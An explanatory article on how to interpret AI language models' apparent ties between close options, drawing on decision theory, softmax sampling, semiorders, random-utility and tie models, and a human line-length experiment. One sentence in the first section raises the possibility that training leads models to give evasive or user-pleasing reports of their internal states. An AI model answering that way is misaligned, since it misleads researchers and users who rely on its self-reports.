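# Do AI agents' ties between close options show that they cannot tell them apart?

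## What does it mean for an AI agent to be tied between two options?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y", which means that the comparison is made from the agent's own standpoint. A preference therefore differs from a judgment about one thing alone ("the soup is good") and from a claim about what is better in general. Decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose, rests on such comparisons, and researchers now apply its vocabulary to AI systems. In most of that work, researchers ask language models, which are programs that generate text, which of two outcomes they would prefer or which of two tasks they would rather do. When a model ranks one option far above the other, its repeated answers mostly agree. When the two are close, it often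 settles on neither. This could happen for several reasons, which have different consequences for what the model can be said to value.

### The vocabulary of preference

Someone who ranks a banana above an apple *strictly prefers* the banana. Someone who ranks a banana and a pineapple equally is *indifferent* between them. Indifference in this sense requires judging that the two are equal in value, and finding them hard to compare is not enough.

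Preferences are *complete* if, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who can rank every dish on a menu, allowing ties, has complete preferences over the menu. A person has incomplete preferences if they cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids or the extinction of the giant panda would be worse, but would not call them equally bad.

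An agent's preferences are *transitive* if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Yolanda, who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries, and so ought to prefer cherries to strawberries. The requirement also covers indifference. An agent that is indifferent between a banana and a pineapple, and between the pineapple and a pear, has to be indifferent between the banana and the pear.

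Preferences with both properties can be represented by numbers. The same chapter illustrates this with an agent who lists her options on lined paper, putting better options on higher lines and options she is indifferent between on the same line. Every option has a line because her preferences are complete, and none needs more than one because they are transitive. A *utility function* is any assignment of numbers that gives options on higher lines higher numbers and options on the same line the same number. The numbers show only how the options rank, not how much pleasure or usefulness they provide.

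Researchers also distinguish *stated* preferences, which an agent reports, from *revealed* preferences, which its choices show. Someone may say they prefer salad but order chips. The two are harder to separate in language models because both kinds of evidence arrive as text. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) relied mainly on stated preferences. It described two states of the world and asked which one the model would prefer. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to carry out the one they picked. The paper counts a choice as revealed only if it has such a consequence for the model, which excludes hypothetical dilemmas like the trolley problem.

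### How a language model chooses

The usual experiment is a *forced choice*. The model reads descriptions of options A and B, plus an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B".

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A rule called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

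P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the *temperature*, which the experimenter sets. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities. A model "chose A" if the software drew the token "A".

Suppose that "A" scores one point higher than "B" and that all other tokens have negligible probability. The model answers "A" 62% of the time at temperature 2, 73% at temperature 1, and 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "A" approaches 100%, however small its lead. A single answer is therefore poor evidence about a close pair, because a tiny lead can look like a firm preference at low temperature, and at a higher temperature the model can choose "B" even when the lead of "A" is real.

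Researchers can address this by repeating the question. In most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues posed each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0 and recorded the *choice probability*, the share of trials in which the model picked a given option. Ten trials is a small sample for close options. An option with a true choice probability of 60% will be picked in five or fewer of ten trials more than a third of the time, so some apparent ties may be due only to the sample size. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoided this problem for seven open-weight models, whose internal computations anyone can inspect, by reading the scores directly. For five commercial models, they had to rely largely on repeated answers.

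Repeating a question does not help if a model favours the label "A", or the first position, regardless of which option is there. Experimenters therefore ask each question in both orders. Buchanan and Foster take label A's lead over label B in the original order, subtract A's lead after the options are swapped, and halve the result. If "A" leads by 3 points in the original order and by 1 after the swap, the difference due to the options is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point, and the remaining 2 points are due to the label or its position. This bias can be very strong. When Buchanan and Foster offered the same investment portfolio under both labels, an unbiased model would have split its choices evenly, but ten of the twelve models picked their favoured label on average about 87% of the time or more. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*,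 also reworded the question and gave the options random labels.

### What "preference" can mean for such a system

None of this settles whether a model wants anything. Wang and colleagues use "preference" for a stable disposition to choose one kind of thing over another, which lets them set aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. Chawla and colleagues say only that a model behaves *as if* its answers came from preference orderings, and make no claim about the mechanism. Mazeika and colleagues go further and hold that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Part of their evidence is that simple statistical predictors trained on a model's internal activations could recover much of the ranking that its choices implied.

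Asking the model to explain a tie does not settle what the tie means. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) treats as contested the assumption that models are inclined to report their internal states accurately, since training may encourage evasive answers or answers that suit the user.

The behavioural reading has a precedent in the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preferences in terms of choice and drop mental states altogether. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives as one reason that a person can prefer x to y and still choose y because she is mistaken about which options are open to her.

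If a preference is only a pattern of choice, then a 50% split between two options is all there is to know about the agent's preference between them, and there is no small difference in value for it to miss. It only makes sense to say that an agent fails to detect a difference if its choices imperfectly track something other than the choices themselves. This could be a feeling, but it could also be an internal score, or a position in a ranking that shows up when the experimenter compares each of the two options with a range of others.

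### Apparent ties and five explanations

An *apparent tie* is a result in which the agent does not reliably choose either option. Its choices may split near 50% or follow the order of presentation, or it may say explicitly that the options are equal. Mazeika and colleagues found a clear case of order-following when they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car. It answered "A" in both orders, so it chose the money in one and the car in the other. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both when they lowered it to $1,000.

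Explicit ties are common too. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares stated and revealed preferences in three language models. It left Claude out of part of the analysis because Claude's answers to the basic questions were too neutral to yield a consistent stated preference. Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse to choose, especially in difficult ethical cases, and may state that they are picking at random.

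Which form a tie takes depends partly on the question, since a model under orders to reply "A" or "B" has no way to answer "equal". The form alone is therefore a weak guide to the cause. There are five main candidates:

- Exact indifference. The agent values the two options equally, so any improvement to one of them, however small, would tip the choice.
- Indiscriminability. One option is worth more to the agent than the other, but by too little for the agent to tell reliably which.
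- A preferential gap. The agent prefers neither option and does not value them equally either, so some improvements to one would still fail to tip the choice.
- A response habit. The agent falls back on a fixed answer, such as always "A", whatever the options happen to be.
- A mixture of conflicting orderings. The agent has several rankings, and different ones govern different answers; if half the answers come from a ranking that favours X and half from one that favours Y, the result is 50%.

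Chawla and colleagues propose the last of these for language models. They reason that these models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from feedback from many annotators who may not share a value system either.

Two studies of choice outside AI help show that different causes can produce the same pattern of choices. In *The random thickness of indifference*, Duffy and Smith (2024) paid participants according to the length of the line they picked from a pair, so everyone had a reason to want the longer one. When the lines were 240 and 239 pixels long, participants picked the longer one in 49.7% of trials, about what chance would produce. When the lines were 240 and 210 pixels long, they picked it in nearly 99%. The first result looks like indifference, but the longer line was worth more and participants failed to see the difference.

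*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) contrasts two hypothetical choices about what to save from a runaway trolley. Someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag has no reason to favour either, while someone choosing between her mother and a thousand strangers has powerful reasons on both sides and may be unable to resolve them. A forced choice records only "A" or "B" in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

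More than one explanation can apply to the same tie. Mazeika and colleagues think models always pick A to express indifference when the format gives them no other way to do so, so the habit would be a result of indifference. A gap in an agent's preferences can also overlap with a failure to discriminate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some incomplete preferences have an underlying complete ranking that the agent could reach by further observation or reflection, while others cannot be resolved.

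### Luce's coffee cups

The classic picture of the problem comes from Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. As Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes the passage, Luce starts with someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. He then imagines 401 cups in a row. The first contains one cube's weight of sugar, each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, and the last contains five cubes. The drinker cannot taste the difference between any cup and its neighbour and so is indifferent between them. Between the first cup and the last he is not indifferent at all. (Later versions change the recipe. Duffy and Smith add a gram at a time to an unsweetened cup, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lines up 1,000 cups that differ by single grains.)

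If the two cups in each of the 400 neighbouring ties were exactly equal in value, then by transitivity the first cup would be equal in value to the last, which is false. So either indifference is not transitive or some of those ties are not cases of exact equality. Luce gave up the transitivity of indifference and built a theory in which a difference in utility produces a preference only when it is large enough to notice. Preferences with this structure are called semiorders.

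An experimenter could set up the same row for an AI agent, with dollars in place of sugar. The argument shows that the ties along such a row cannot all be exact indifference, but it does not identify the cause of any single tie. A tie between a car and a sum of money might have a different cause from a tie between two nearly identical cups.

### Why the reading of ties matters

Explanations of GPT-4o's tie between the car and $3,000 differ on what the car is worth to the model. If the tie is exact indifference, the car is worth $3,000, and the model should choose $3,001 over it. If the model cannot discriminate finely enough, the car has a price somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, and closer testing might narrow the range. A habit of answering "A" whenever the options are close would also hide a price within that range, though a different question format might reveal it. On the mixture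 view, the car has several prices, one for each ranking. If there is a preferential gap, the car has no price in dollars, because over a range of sums the money is neither better than the car, nor worse, nor equal to it.

Published findings about AI values depend on the same choice. Mazeika and colleagues fit their utilities with a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average and the higher draw wins. In that model, a choice probability of 50% implies that the two averages are equal. They also pool the answers from both orders, so an AI that always picks "A" is recorded as choosing each outcome half the time. This pulls the two fitted utilities together, whatever the cause of the behaviour.

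"Utility Engineering" derives trade-off rates from these fitted utilities by finding the quantities of two goods that have the same utility. It reports, for example, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Such a rate is a prediction about where the model would be tied, and it is a single number only if tied options are equal in value.

Claims that AI agents have coherent preferences face the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness, meaning choice probabilities further from 50%, as a sign that larger models have more complete preferences. But their definition of completeness allows indifference. A thousand results near 50% could come from an agent that is exactly indifferent between the options in every pair, and so has complete preferences over them, or from an agent with a preferential gap in every pair, whose preferences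 are incomplete.

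## How do small differences in value turn into ties?

In the row of coffee cups, neighbouring cups differ by too little for the drinker to notice. Luce developed two theories of this kind of failure, one in the 1956 paper on semiorders and the other in a 1959 book. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, calls the first a theory of limited discrimination and the second a theory of error-prone discrimination. On the first theory, small differences have no effect on what the agent prefers. On the second, every difference has some effect, but the agent makes mistakes, and makes more of them when the difference is small. Either can produce an apparent tie between options of unequal value, but the two theories make different predictions about repeated choices between the same close pair.

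### A fixed threshold

Let u(x) be the value of option x to the agent, and let δ be a fixed positive amount. In a semiorder,

the agent prefers x to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ

The agent has no preference between two options when their values differ by δ or less. Suppose the coffee drinker notices a difference only if it is larger than half a cube of sugar, or 50 steps along the row. He then has no preference between the first cup and any cup up to the 51st, but he prefers the first to the 52nd and every later cup.

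Luce's own version was more general because it let the just noticeable change in utility vary with the level of utility. (In human perception, the just noticeable change usually grows with the magnitude of the stimulus, a regularity known as Weber's law.) For a finite set of options, this variation permits no new patterns of preference, because rescaling the utilities can make the just noticeable change constant.

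Preferences over a finite set of options have this structure exactly when they satisfy three axioms. Luce's original list was more complicated. Horan uses a shorter one from Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes (1958), which in words runs as follows:

- The agent never prefers an option to itself.
- If the agent prefers x to w and y to z, it also prefers x to z or y to w.
- If the agent prefers x to y and y to z, then for any other option w it prefers x to w or w to z.

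The second axiom holds because whichever of x and y has the higher utility also beats the option that the other beats. The third holds because x and z are more than two thresholds apart, so no option can lie within one threshold of both.

This third axiom limits which ties a threshold can explain. Suppose a model reliably prefers $4,000 to $3,000 and $3,000 to $2,000, but has no preference between a car and either $4,000 or $2,000. No fixed threshold can produce that pattern. A tie that persists across a wide range of noticeable improvements is therefore evidence that the model isn't simply failing to tell the options apart.

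The utilities in a semiorder also carry more information than a ranking. Suppose an agent prefers the first of three cups to the third but has no preference between the second and either of the others. The utilities 2, 1 and 0 fit this agent if δ is 1. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 put the cups in the same order but do not fit with the same δ, since they would make every difference noticeable.

Comparing each of two tied options with a third can show which one ranks higher. The drinker cannot tell the first cup from the second when he compares them directly. But he prefers the first cup to the 52nd and has no preference between the second and the 52nd, so the first and second cups do not have the same value to him.

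As Horan points out, the theory doesn't predict which option the agent will take when the difference is below the threshold. In a forced choice, the agent might pick at random or always answer "A", and a semiorder is compatible with both. Above the threshold, the theory doesn't allow for mistakes.

### Noise in the comparison

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a different mechanism in 1927, the same one that Mazeika and colleagues assume when they fit utilities. The agent's impression of each option's value varies from one occasion to the next, and the higher impression wins. This is a *random utility model*. In the simplest version, the noise on each option is independent and follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, so the choice probability is

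P(x over y) = Φ( (u(x) − u(y)) / (σ√2) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The factor √2 appears because the difference between two independent impressions varies more than either impression alone.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model in 1952. It assigns each option a positive strength α:

P(x over y) = α(x) / (α(x) + α(y))

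If the strength is the exponential of a utility, α = eᵘ, the formula becomes

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

and depends only on the difference between the two utilities. Luce's 1959 theory leads to the same formula from an axiom about choice. One consequence of that axiom is that the odds of choosing x over y do not depend on which other options are available.

The table gives the choice probabilities for different gaps in value. The unit of the gap is σ in Thurstone's model and the logistic curve's scale in Bradley and Terry's, so the columns are not strictly comparable, although the curves are similar.

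| Gap in value (noise units) | Better option chosen, Thurstone | Better option chosen, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 88.1% |

Almost no experiment would detect a real gap of 0.1 units. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an experimenter would need about 3,100 trials for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from an even split at the 5% significance level. A gap of 0.5 units would need about 130 trials. Mazeika and colleagues mostly used ten trials per prompt, which is barely enough to detect a gap of 2 units.

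This account explains the coffee puzzle without a threshold. Suppose that each of the 400 steps adds a hundredth of a cube and lowers the cup's value by 0.01 noise units. Neighbouring cups then always differ in value, but the drinker picks the better one only 50.25% of the time, which anyone would record as a tie. The first and last cups are 4 units apart, and he picks the better of those about 98% of the time.

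When every token except "A" and "B" has negligible probability, the softmax rule for a language model's forced choice reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula above, with the temperature setting the scale of the noise. But this randomness enters after the model has computed its scores, so sampling can produce a split near 50% even when the scores contain a small, stable difference. To show that the model cannot tell the options apart, an experimenter would have to find the failure in the scores, for example by showing that the higher-scoring option changes whenever the question is reworded.

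### How thresholds and noise meet

To measure a discrimination threshold, a psychologist first has to choose a detection rate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an agent picks the better option 60% of the time at a gap of 0.41 units, 75% at 1.10 and 90% at 2.20. Any of these gaps is a legitimate threshold for the same agent, and nothing special happens in the agent at any of them.

Suppose the experimenter now records a preference for x over y whenever the choice probability exceeds 75%. The recorded preferences form a semiorder with δ equal to 1.10, although the agent has only noise and no threshold. So a semiorder in an agent's recorded preferences does not show that small differences have no effect on the agent. Horan notes that Luce used probability cut-offs of this kind in 1959.

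Choice probabilities are better evidence. If the agent has a sharp threshold and guesses below it, it should choose the better option 50% of the time until the gap in value reaches the threshold, and 100% of the time after that. If there is only noise, the probability of choosing the better option should start to rise as soon as there is any gap.

Horan's own model combines the two. The agent first eliminates every option that it can clearly see is inferior, then chooses among the rest with probabilities proportional to their values. The model represents the first step by giving each option a range of values, and the agent eliminates an option if another's whole range lies above its own. For instance, suppose an option of value v has a range from v to 4v. The agent then chooses an option worth three times as much as its rival 75% of the time, as in Bradley and Terry's model. It always chooses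 an option worth five times as much, because that option's range starts above where its rival's ends.

This model avoids a weakness in each of the older theories. The semiorder makes no prediction about choices between close options, while the Bradley-Terry model gives even a very poor option some chance of winning. But the model is difficult to test, because the only evidence of its first step is a choice probability of exactly zero. An option with a true probability of 1% will go unchosen in about 90% of ten-trial samples. Softmax also never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a language model sampled from its full distribution at a positive temperature could not strictly meet this condition.

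Pure noise models also cannot explain why an agent would report a tie. Two impressions drawn from continuous distributions are equal with probability zero, so even an agent that chooses each option half the time gets a higher impression from one of them on every occasion. Flanigan and Si prove a more general version of this point. In their framework, standard random utility models correspond to a special case in which all the evidence about a pair reduces to one difference in score, and indecision becomes noise between decisive answers.

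### Adding "equal" as an outcome

Judges who compare things in pairs sometimes report ties. For example, a person or model comparing two chatbot responses may find neither better. A common shortcut is to count each tie as half a win and half a loss, then fit the Bradley-Terry model. This treats a judge who answered "equal" ten times the same as one who chose each side five times. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) argues that a model that includes ties explicitly is more natural.

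Statisticians have modeled ties as a third outcome since around 1960, when Glenn and David added a threshold to Thurstone's model. Two later versions, both based on Bradley and Terry's model, are now standard.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge's perception might not be sharp enough to detect a small difference, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recount. The judge perceives the true gap u(x) − u(y) plus logistic noise. If the perceived gap is above a threshold η, the judge chooses x. If it is below −η, the judge chooses y, and anything between the two produces a tie. The probability of choosing x is therefore the Bradley-Terry probability for a gap reduced by η:

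P(x wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y) − η))

With κ = e^η, and strengths in place of utilities, the three probabilities are

P(x wins) = α(x) / (α(x) + κα(y))

P(y wins) = α(y) / (κα(x) + α(y))

P(tie) = 1 − P(x wins) − P(y wins) = (κ² − 1) × P(x wins) × P(y wins)

Suppose that x has strength 3, y has strength 2, and κ is 2. Then x wins with probability 3/(3 + 4), or 42.9%, and y wins with probability 2/(6 + 2), or 25%. The remaining 32.1% are ties. If ties were not possible, x would win 60% of the time.

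The judge compares the threshold, η, with a noisy difference between the utilities, which changes from one occasion to the next. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) says that a tie results when the difference between two scores is less than η, but this is only approximately right. In this example, the utilities differ by 0.41, which is less than the threshold of 0.69, yet ties make up less than a third of the outcomes.

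Roger Davidson (1970) began from Luce's choice axiom instead. The axiom requires the odds between the two wins to equal the ratio of strengths, and the Rao-Kupper model breaks that requirement. Davidson kept it and assumed that the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of the two wins. The outcomes then occur in the proportions

x wins : y wins : tie = α(x) : α(y) : ν√(α(x)α(y))

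where ν controls how common ties are. With strengths 3 and 2 and ν equal to 1, the proportions are 3 : 2 : 2.45. Dividing by their sum gives 40.3% for x, 26.8% for y and 32.9% for a tie.

The tie rates are so close because both examples use settings that make equally strong options tie a third of the time. When the answer isn't a tie, x wins 60% of the time in Davidson's model, as it would without ties, but 63.2% in Rao and Kupper's. Ties also decline more slowly in Davidson's model as the gap grows. If one option is ten times as strong, the Davidson example gives 22.3% ties and the Rao-Kupper example 11.9%.

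*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as a gate that determines whether there is a tie, followed, if there is none, by a choice that follows the Bradley-Terry formula. A language model choosing among the tokens "A", "B" and "equal" at temperature 1 would follow Davidson's formula exactly if the score of "equal" were always the average of the other two scores plus a constant, but nothing in the way these models work guarantees this.

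Davidson's model supports the half-win shortcut for ranking items, but not for measuring the gaps between them. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that when every item meets every other equally often, the model ranks items exactly as a league table would with two points for a win and one for a tie. The shortcut gives the same order. In the Davidson example, however, splitting the ties gives x a share of 56.7%, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a gap of 0.27, while the true gap is 0.41. A researcher using the shortcut there to measure how much more an agent values one thing than another would underestimate the difference by a third.

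Fitting either model does not show why the ties occur. Davidson's model assumes nothing about perception, and *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies both models to wins and ties computed from tables of zeros and ones, where a tie is an equal result and no judge has to perceive anything. A good fit to Rao and Kupper's formula is therefore weak evidence that an agent failed to see a difference.

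The models also separate a judge's ability to discriminate from its readiness to report a tie. In the Rao-Kupper model, two exactly equal options tie with probability (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), so a judge with a κ of 1 never reports a tie between them, and a judge with a κ of 3 reports a tie half the time. Chen and colleagues used the formulas to train language models on pairs labelled as ties. They chose 3 by assuming that equally matched items tie half the time, but κ has to be measured for a real judge.

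### Judging lines of nearly equal length

Duffy and Smith recorded both people's forced choices and their stated ties for the same pairs of lines. With line length, unlike most things people value, the experimenters know which option is better.

The analysis covers 113 participants and twelve pairs of lines. The longer line was 240 pixels, about 11 centimetres, and the other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter. Participants could see only one line at a time. They clicked on the left or right half of the screen to reveal the line there and hide the other, and could switch as often as they liked. Everyone judged each pair five times with two possible answers, left and right, and five times with a third answer also available, which had the computer flip a coin for them. The two formats alternated in blocks of 20 trials.

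The experimenters told participants that one line was longer in every trial. Payment ranged from nothing for a 210-pixel line to $10 for a 240-pixel one, and depended on one randomly selected trial of each format. Each pair produced 565 answers per format, with these results:

| Difference in pixels | Two answers: longer line | Three answers: longer line | Three answers: indifferent | Three answers: shorter line |
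|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 45.8% | 18.6% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 47.8% | 16.6% | 35.6% |
| 3 | 59.6% | 54.9% | 15.6% | 29.6% |
| 4 | 65.7% | 54.3% | 18.1% | 27.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 60.2% | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| 7 | 74.2% | 66.5% | 15.0% | 18.4% |
| 9 | 80.4% | 69.7% | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| 11 | 85.1% | 77.9% | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| 13 | 87.8% | 81.9% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| 15 | 91.0% | 85.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
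| 20 | 96.5% | 92.4% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 98.6% | 96.8% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

Accuracy in the forced choices rises gradually as the difference in length grows, with no long flat stretch at 50% followed by a jump, so noise describes the data for this task better than a sharp threshold does. Pooling 113 people with different sharp thresholds could also smooth the curve, but Duffy and Smith found a gradual relationship in their earlier line experiments too. If the discrimination threshold is the difference at which people choose correctly 75% of the time, it lies between 7 and 9 pixels, or around 3% of the line's length.

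When the two lines differed in length by 1 pixel, forced choices were no better than chance, but participants who could declare indifference did so in only 105 of 565 trials. In the other 460 they chose a line, and 201 times they chose the shorter one. Of the 113 participants, 55 never declared indifference for this pair, and only one did so all five times.

The same randomness appears throughout the experiment. In 518 cases, a participant chose indifference at least once for a pair, but in only three of those did the participant choose it all five times. Under a semiorder, participants would choose indifference for a given pair every time or never, because a fixed difference is either above the threshold or below it. Duffy and Smith conclude that indifference is "thick", meaning that it covers a range of differences, and also random.

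One possible model applies two thresholds to noisy impressions, one between "left" and "indifferent" and one between "indifferent" and "right". Rao and Kupper's model has this structure, and the published counts allow a rough estimate of its threshold, η. For differences of 1 to 13 pixels, the formula for ties puts η between 0.34 and 0.40 noise units, which is about two and a half pixels on the forced-choice curve. So participants tended to declare indifference when the lines *seemed* to be within about two and a half pixels of each other, although they needed a real difference of more than 7 pixels to be right three times out of four. The estimate fails at the largest differences. At 20 pixels, a threshold of that size predicts about 9 declarations of indifference, but there were 34.

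People therefore fail to tell the lines apart more often than they report a tie. The payment rule is a likely reason. Someone who cannot see which line is longer wins equally often, on average, by guessing or by letting the computer flip a coin, so they have no reason to prefer the coin flip. A 1-pixel difference is also worth only 33 cents, even if the trial counts. Duffy and Smith add that some participants may have randomised their own answers by naming different lines on different occasions, which would hide still more indifference.

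The data also suggest that stated ties depend on more than the size of the difference. Risk-averse participants chose the coin flip more often, as did participants who believed that the coin was kind to other people. Some people may prefer a coin with known odds to trusting their own eyesight, whose odds they do not know, which would increase the number of stated ties. Participants were also about 2 percentage points more likely to declare indifference when the longer line was on the right side of the screen.

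However, participants took about 6% longer to declare indifference than to choose the shorter line by mistake, after adjustment for the participant, the size of the difference and the number of trials already completed. They also looked at the lines slightly more often before declaring indifference. These results are more consistent with participants searching for a difference and giving up than with participants declaring indifference out of laziness.

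The 49.7% also doesn't prove that a 1-pixel difference had no effect. With 565 answers, the margin of error runs from roughly 46% to 54%. When participants could give the third answer but still named a line, they picked the longer one in 259 of 460 trials, or 56%. Duffy and Smith take this as a sign that perception is not constant even across a single pixel. A forced-choice result at chance can therefore overstate people's failure to tell options apart, while a count of stated ties understates it.

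For AI agents, the error in stated ties could differ in size and direction. The human participants had money at stake and no training in how to answer. A language model may have learned to give neutral answers to sensitive questions, which could explain Claude's neutrality in *Alignment Revisited*. In Rao and Kupper's terms, such a model could have a high η on those questions and declare ties between options even when it clearly favors one in forced choices.

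## Are preferences transitive when small differences go unnoticed?

An agent that misses small differences can still have transitive strict preferences, although its ties will not be transitive. Strict preferences can never form a cycle under the fixed threshold of Luce's 1956 theory. When choices are noisy, how much transitivity remains depends on the noise. But an agent that ignores small differences in just one attribute of its options can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

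### Preferences and ties under a threshold

Suppose an agent with threshold δ prefers x to y and y to z. By the definition of a semiorder,

u(x) > u(y) + δ and u(y) > u(z) + δ

so u(x) > u(z) + 2δ > u(z) + δ

and the agent prefers x to z. The argument extends to chains of any length, which is why a threshold on value can't produce a cycle by itself.

Ties need not be transitive. Suppose δ is 1 and x, y and z have values 1.2, 0.6 and 0. The agent has no preference between x and y, or between y and z, because each gap is 0.6, which is less than δ. But x and z are 1.2 apart, so the agent prefers x to z. *Unit representation of semiorders I* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2021) treats a semiorder as two relations: a strict preference, which is transitive, and an indifference, which need not be. In that paper, "indifference" means only that neither option is preferred, so it covers options the agent cannot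 tell apart as well as exactly equal ones.

If the agent prefers x to y and is tied between y and z, it may or may not prefer x to z, but it cannot prefer z to x. Since x exceeds y in value by more than δ, and z exceeds y by at most δ, x is worth more than z even if the agent cannot tell when it compares them directly.

### The ranking behind the ties

Bouyssou and Pirlot use indirect evidence of this kind to define the *trace* of a semiorder. Option x ranks at least as high as option y in the trace if two conditions hold for every option z:

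- If the agent prefers y to z, it also prefers x to z.
- If the agent prefers z to x, it also prefers z to y.

In other words, x beats everything that y beats, and everything that beats x also beats y. The trace is transitive because if both conditions hold between x and y, and between y and z, they also hold between x and z. It is complete because the option with the higher value always meets both conditions. A higher value can only increase the number of options it beats and reduce the number that beat it.

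The Scott-Suppes axioms give the same result without reference to values. The trace could fail to rank x and y in only two ways. Each might beat (or each might lose to) something that the other does not, which the second axiom rules out. Or one of them might be the middle option in a chain of three, each preferred to the next, while the other is tied with both ends, which the third axiom rules out.

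In the example with values 1.2, 0.6 and 0, the agent prefers x to z and ties the other two pairs, which is enough to recover the whole ranking. The trace ranks x above y because x beats z and y does not, and it ranks y above z because z loses to x and y does not.

The same method works for the coffee drinker who notices only differences of more than 50 steps. For any two neighbouring cups among the 401, a third cup is 51 steps from one and 50 from the other, so the trace ranks all 401 cups without ties. If the experimenter had only the first 60 cups, the drinker could not tell any of cups 10 to 51 from any other cup, and the trace would leave those 42 cups tied. A tie in the trace may therefore mean only that the experiment had too few options to compare with.

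The method also relies on accurate records of preferences right at the threshold. If the drinker's choices are noisy, his comparisons of the first two cups with the 52nd will look almost identical, although only one difference is large enough for him to notice.

The trace can give contradictory rankings when an agent's preferences are not a semiorder. In the earlier example, the agent treats a car as tied with both $4,000 and $2,000. The agent prefers $3,000 to $2,000 but does not prefer the car to $2,000, so the trace ranks $3,000 above the car. But the agent also prefers $4,000 to $3,000 and does not prefer $4,000 to the car, so the trace ranks the car above $3,000.

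### Transitivity for choice probabilities

When an agent's choices vary from trial to trial, we have to define transitivity in terms of choice probabilities. Suppose that x beats y in at least half of trials, and y beats z in at least half of trials. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires x to beat z in at least half of trials. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires x's win rate against z to be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies a version in between, which requires x's win rate against z to be higher than the smaller of the other two, or all three rates to be equal. If x beats y 60% of the time and y beats z 80% of the time, then x must beat z at least 50% of the time under the weak form, more than 60% under the moderate form and at least 80% under the strong form.

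Independent, identically distributed noise implies the strong form. If every option's value carries independent noise from the same continuous distribution, the choice probability depends only on the gap between the average values:

P(x over y) = F(u(x) − u(y))

where F is 50% at a gap of zero and never falls as the gap grows. If x wins at least half the time against y, and y against z, then neither gap is negative. The gap between x and z is the sum of the two, so it is at least as large as either, and so is the choice probability. This covers both the Bradley-Terry model and the simplest version of Thurstone's.

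Under the strong form, if the agent splits its choices evenly between x and y, it must choose x and y with the same probability against every other option. He and Natenzon recount a counterexample that other writers attribute to L. J. Savage. A child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child immediately picks it over the first bicycle but still hesitates between it and the pony. If the child chooses the plain bicycle over the pony half the time, and the bicycle with the bell over the plain one every time, the strong form requires the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time.

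Random utility models can accommodate the child if the noise differs between options. With independent normal noise, the choice probability is

P(x over y) = Φ( (u(x) − u(y)) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where σₓ and σᵧ are the standard deviations of the noise on x and y. Let x, y and z have average values of 2, 1 and 0.9, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. Then:

- x beats y almost 100% of the time, because the gap of 1 is about seven times the combined noise of 0.14.
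- y beats z 50.4% of the time, because the gap is 0.1 and the combined noise is about 10.
- x beats z 54.4% of the time, because the gap is 1.1 and the combined noise is again about 10.

The strong form would require x to beat z almost every time, so it fails badly. The weak form holds, as it always does when the noise is independent and normal, because the option with the higher average wins more than half the time whatever the standard deviations are. In a short experiment, z would look tied with both x and y even though x is clearly better than y. That resembles a preferential gap, but z has a definite average value here, and the agent's impression of it is very unreliable.

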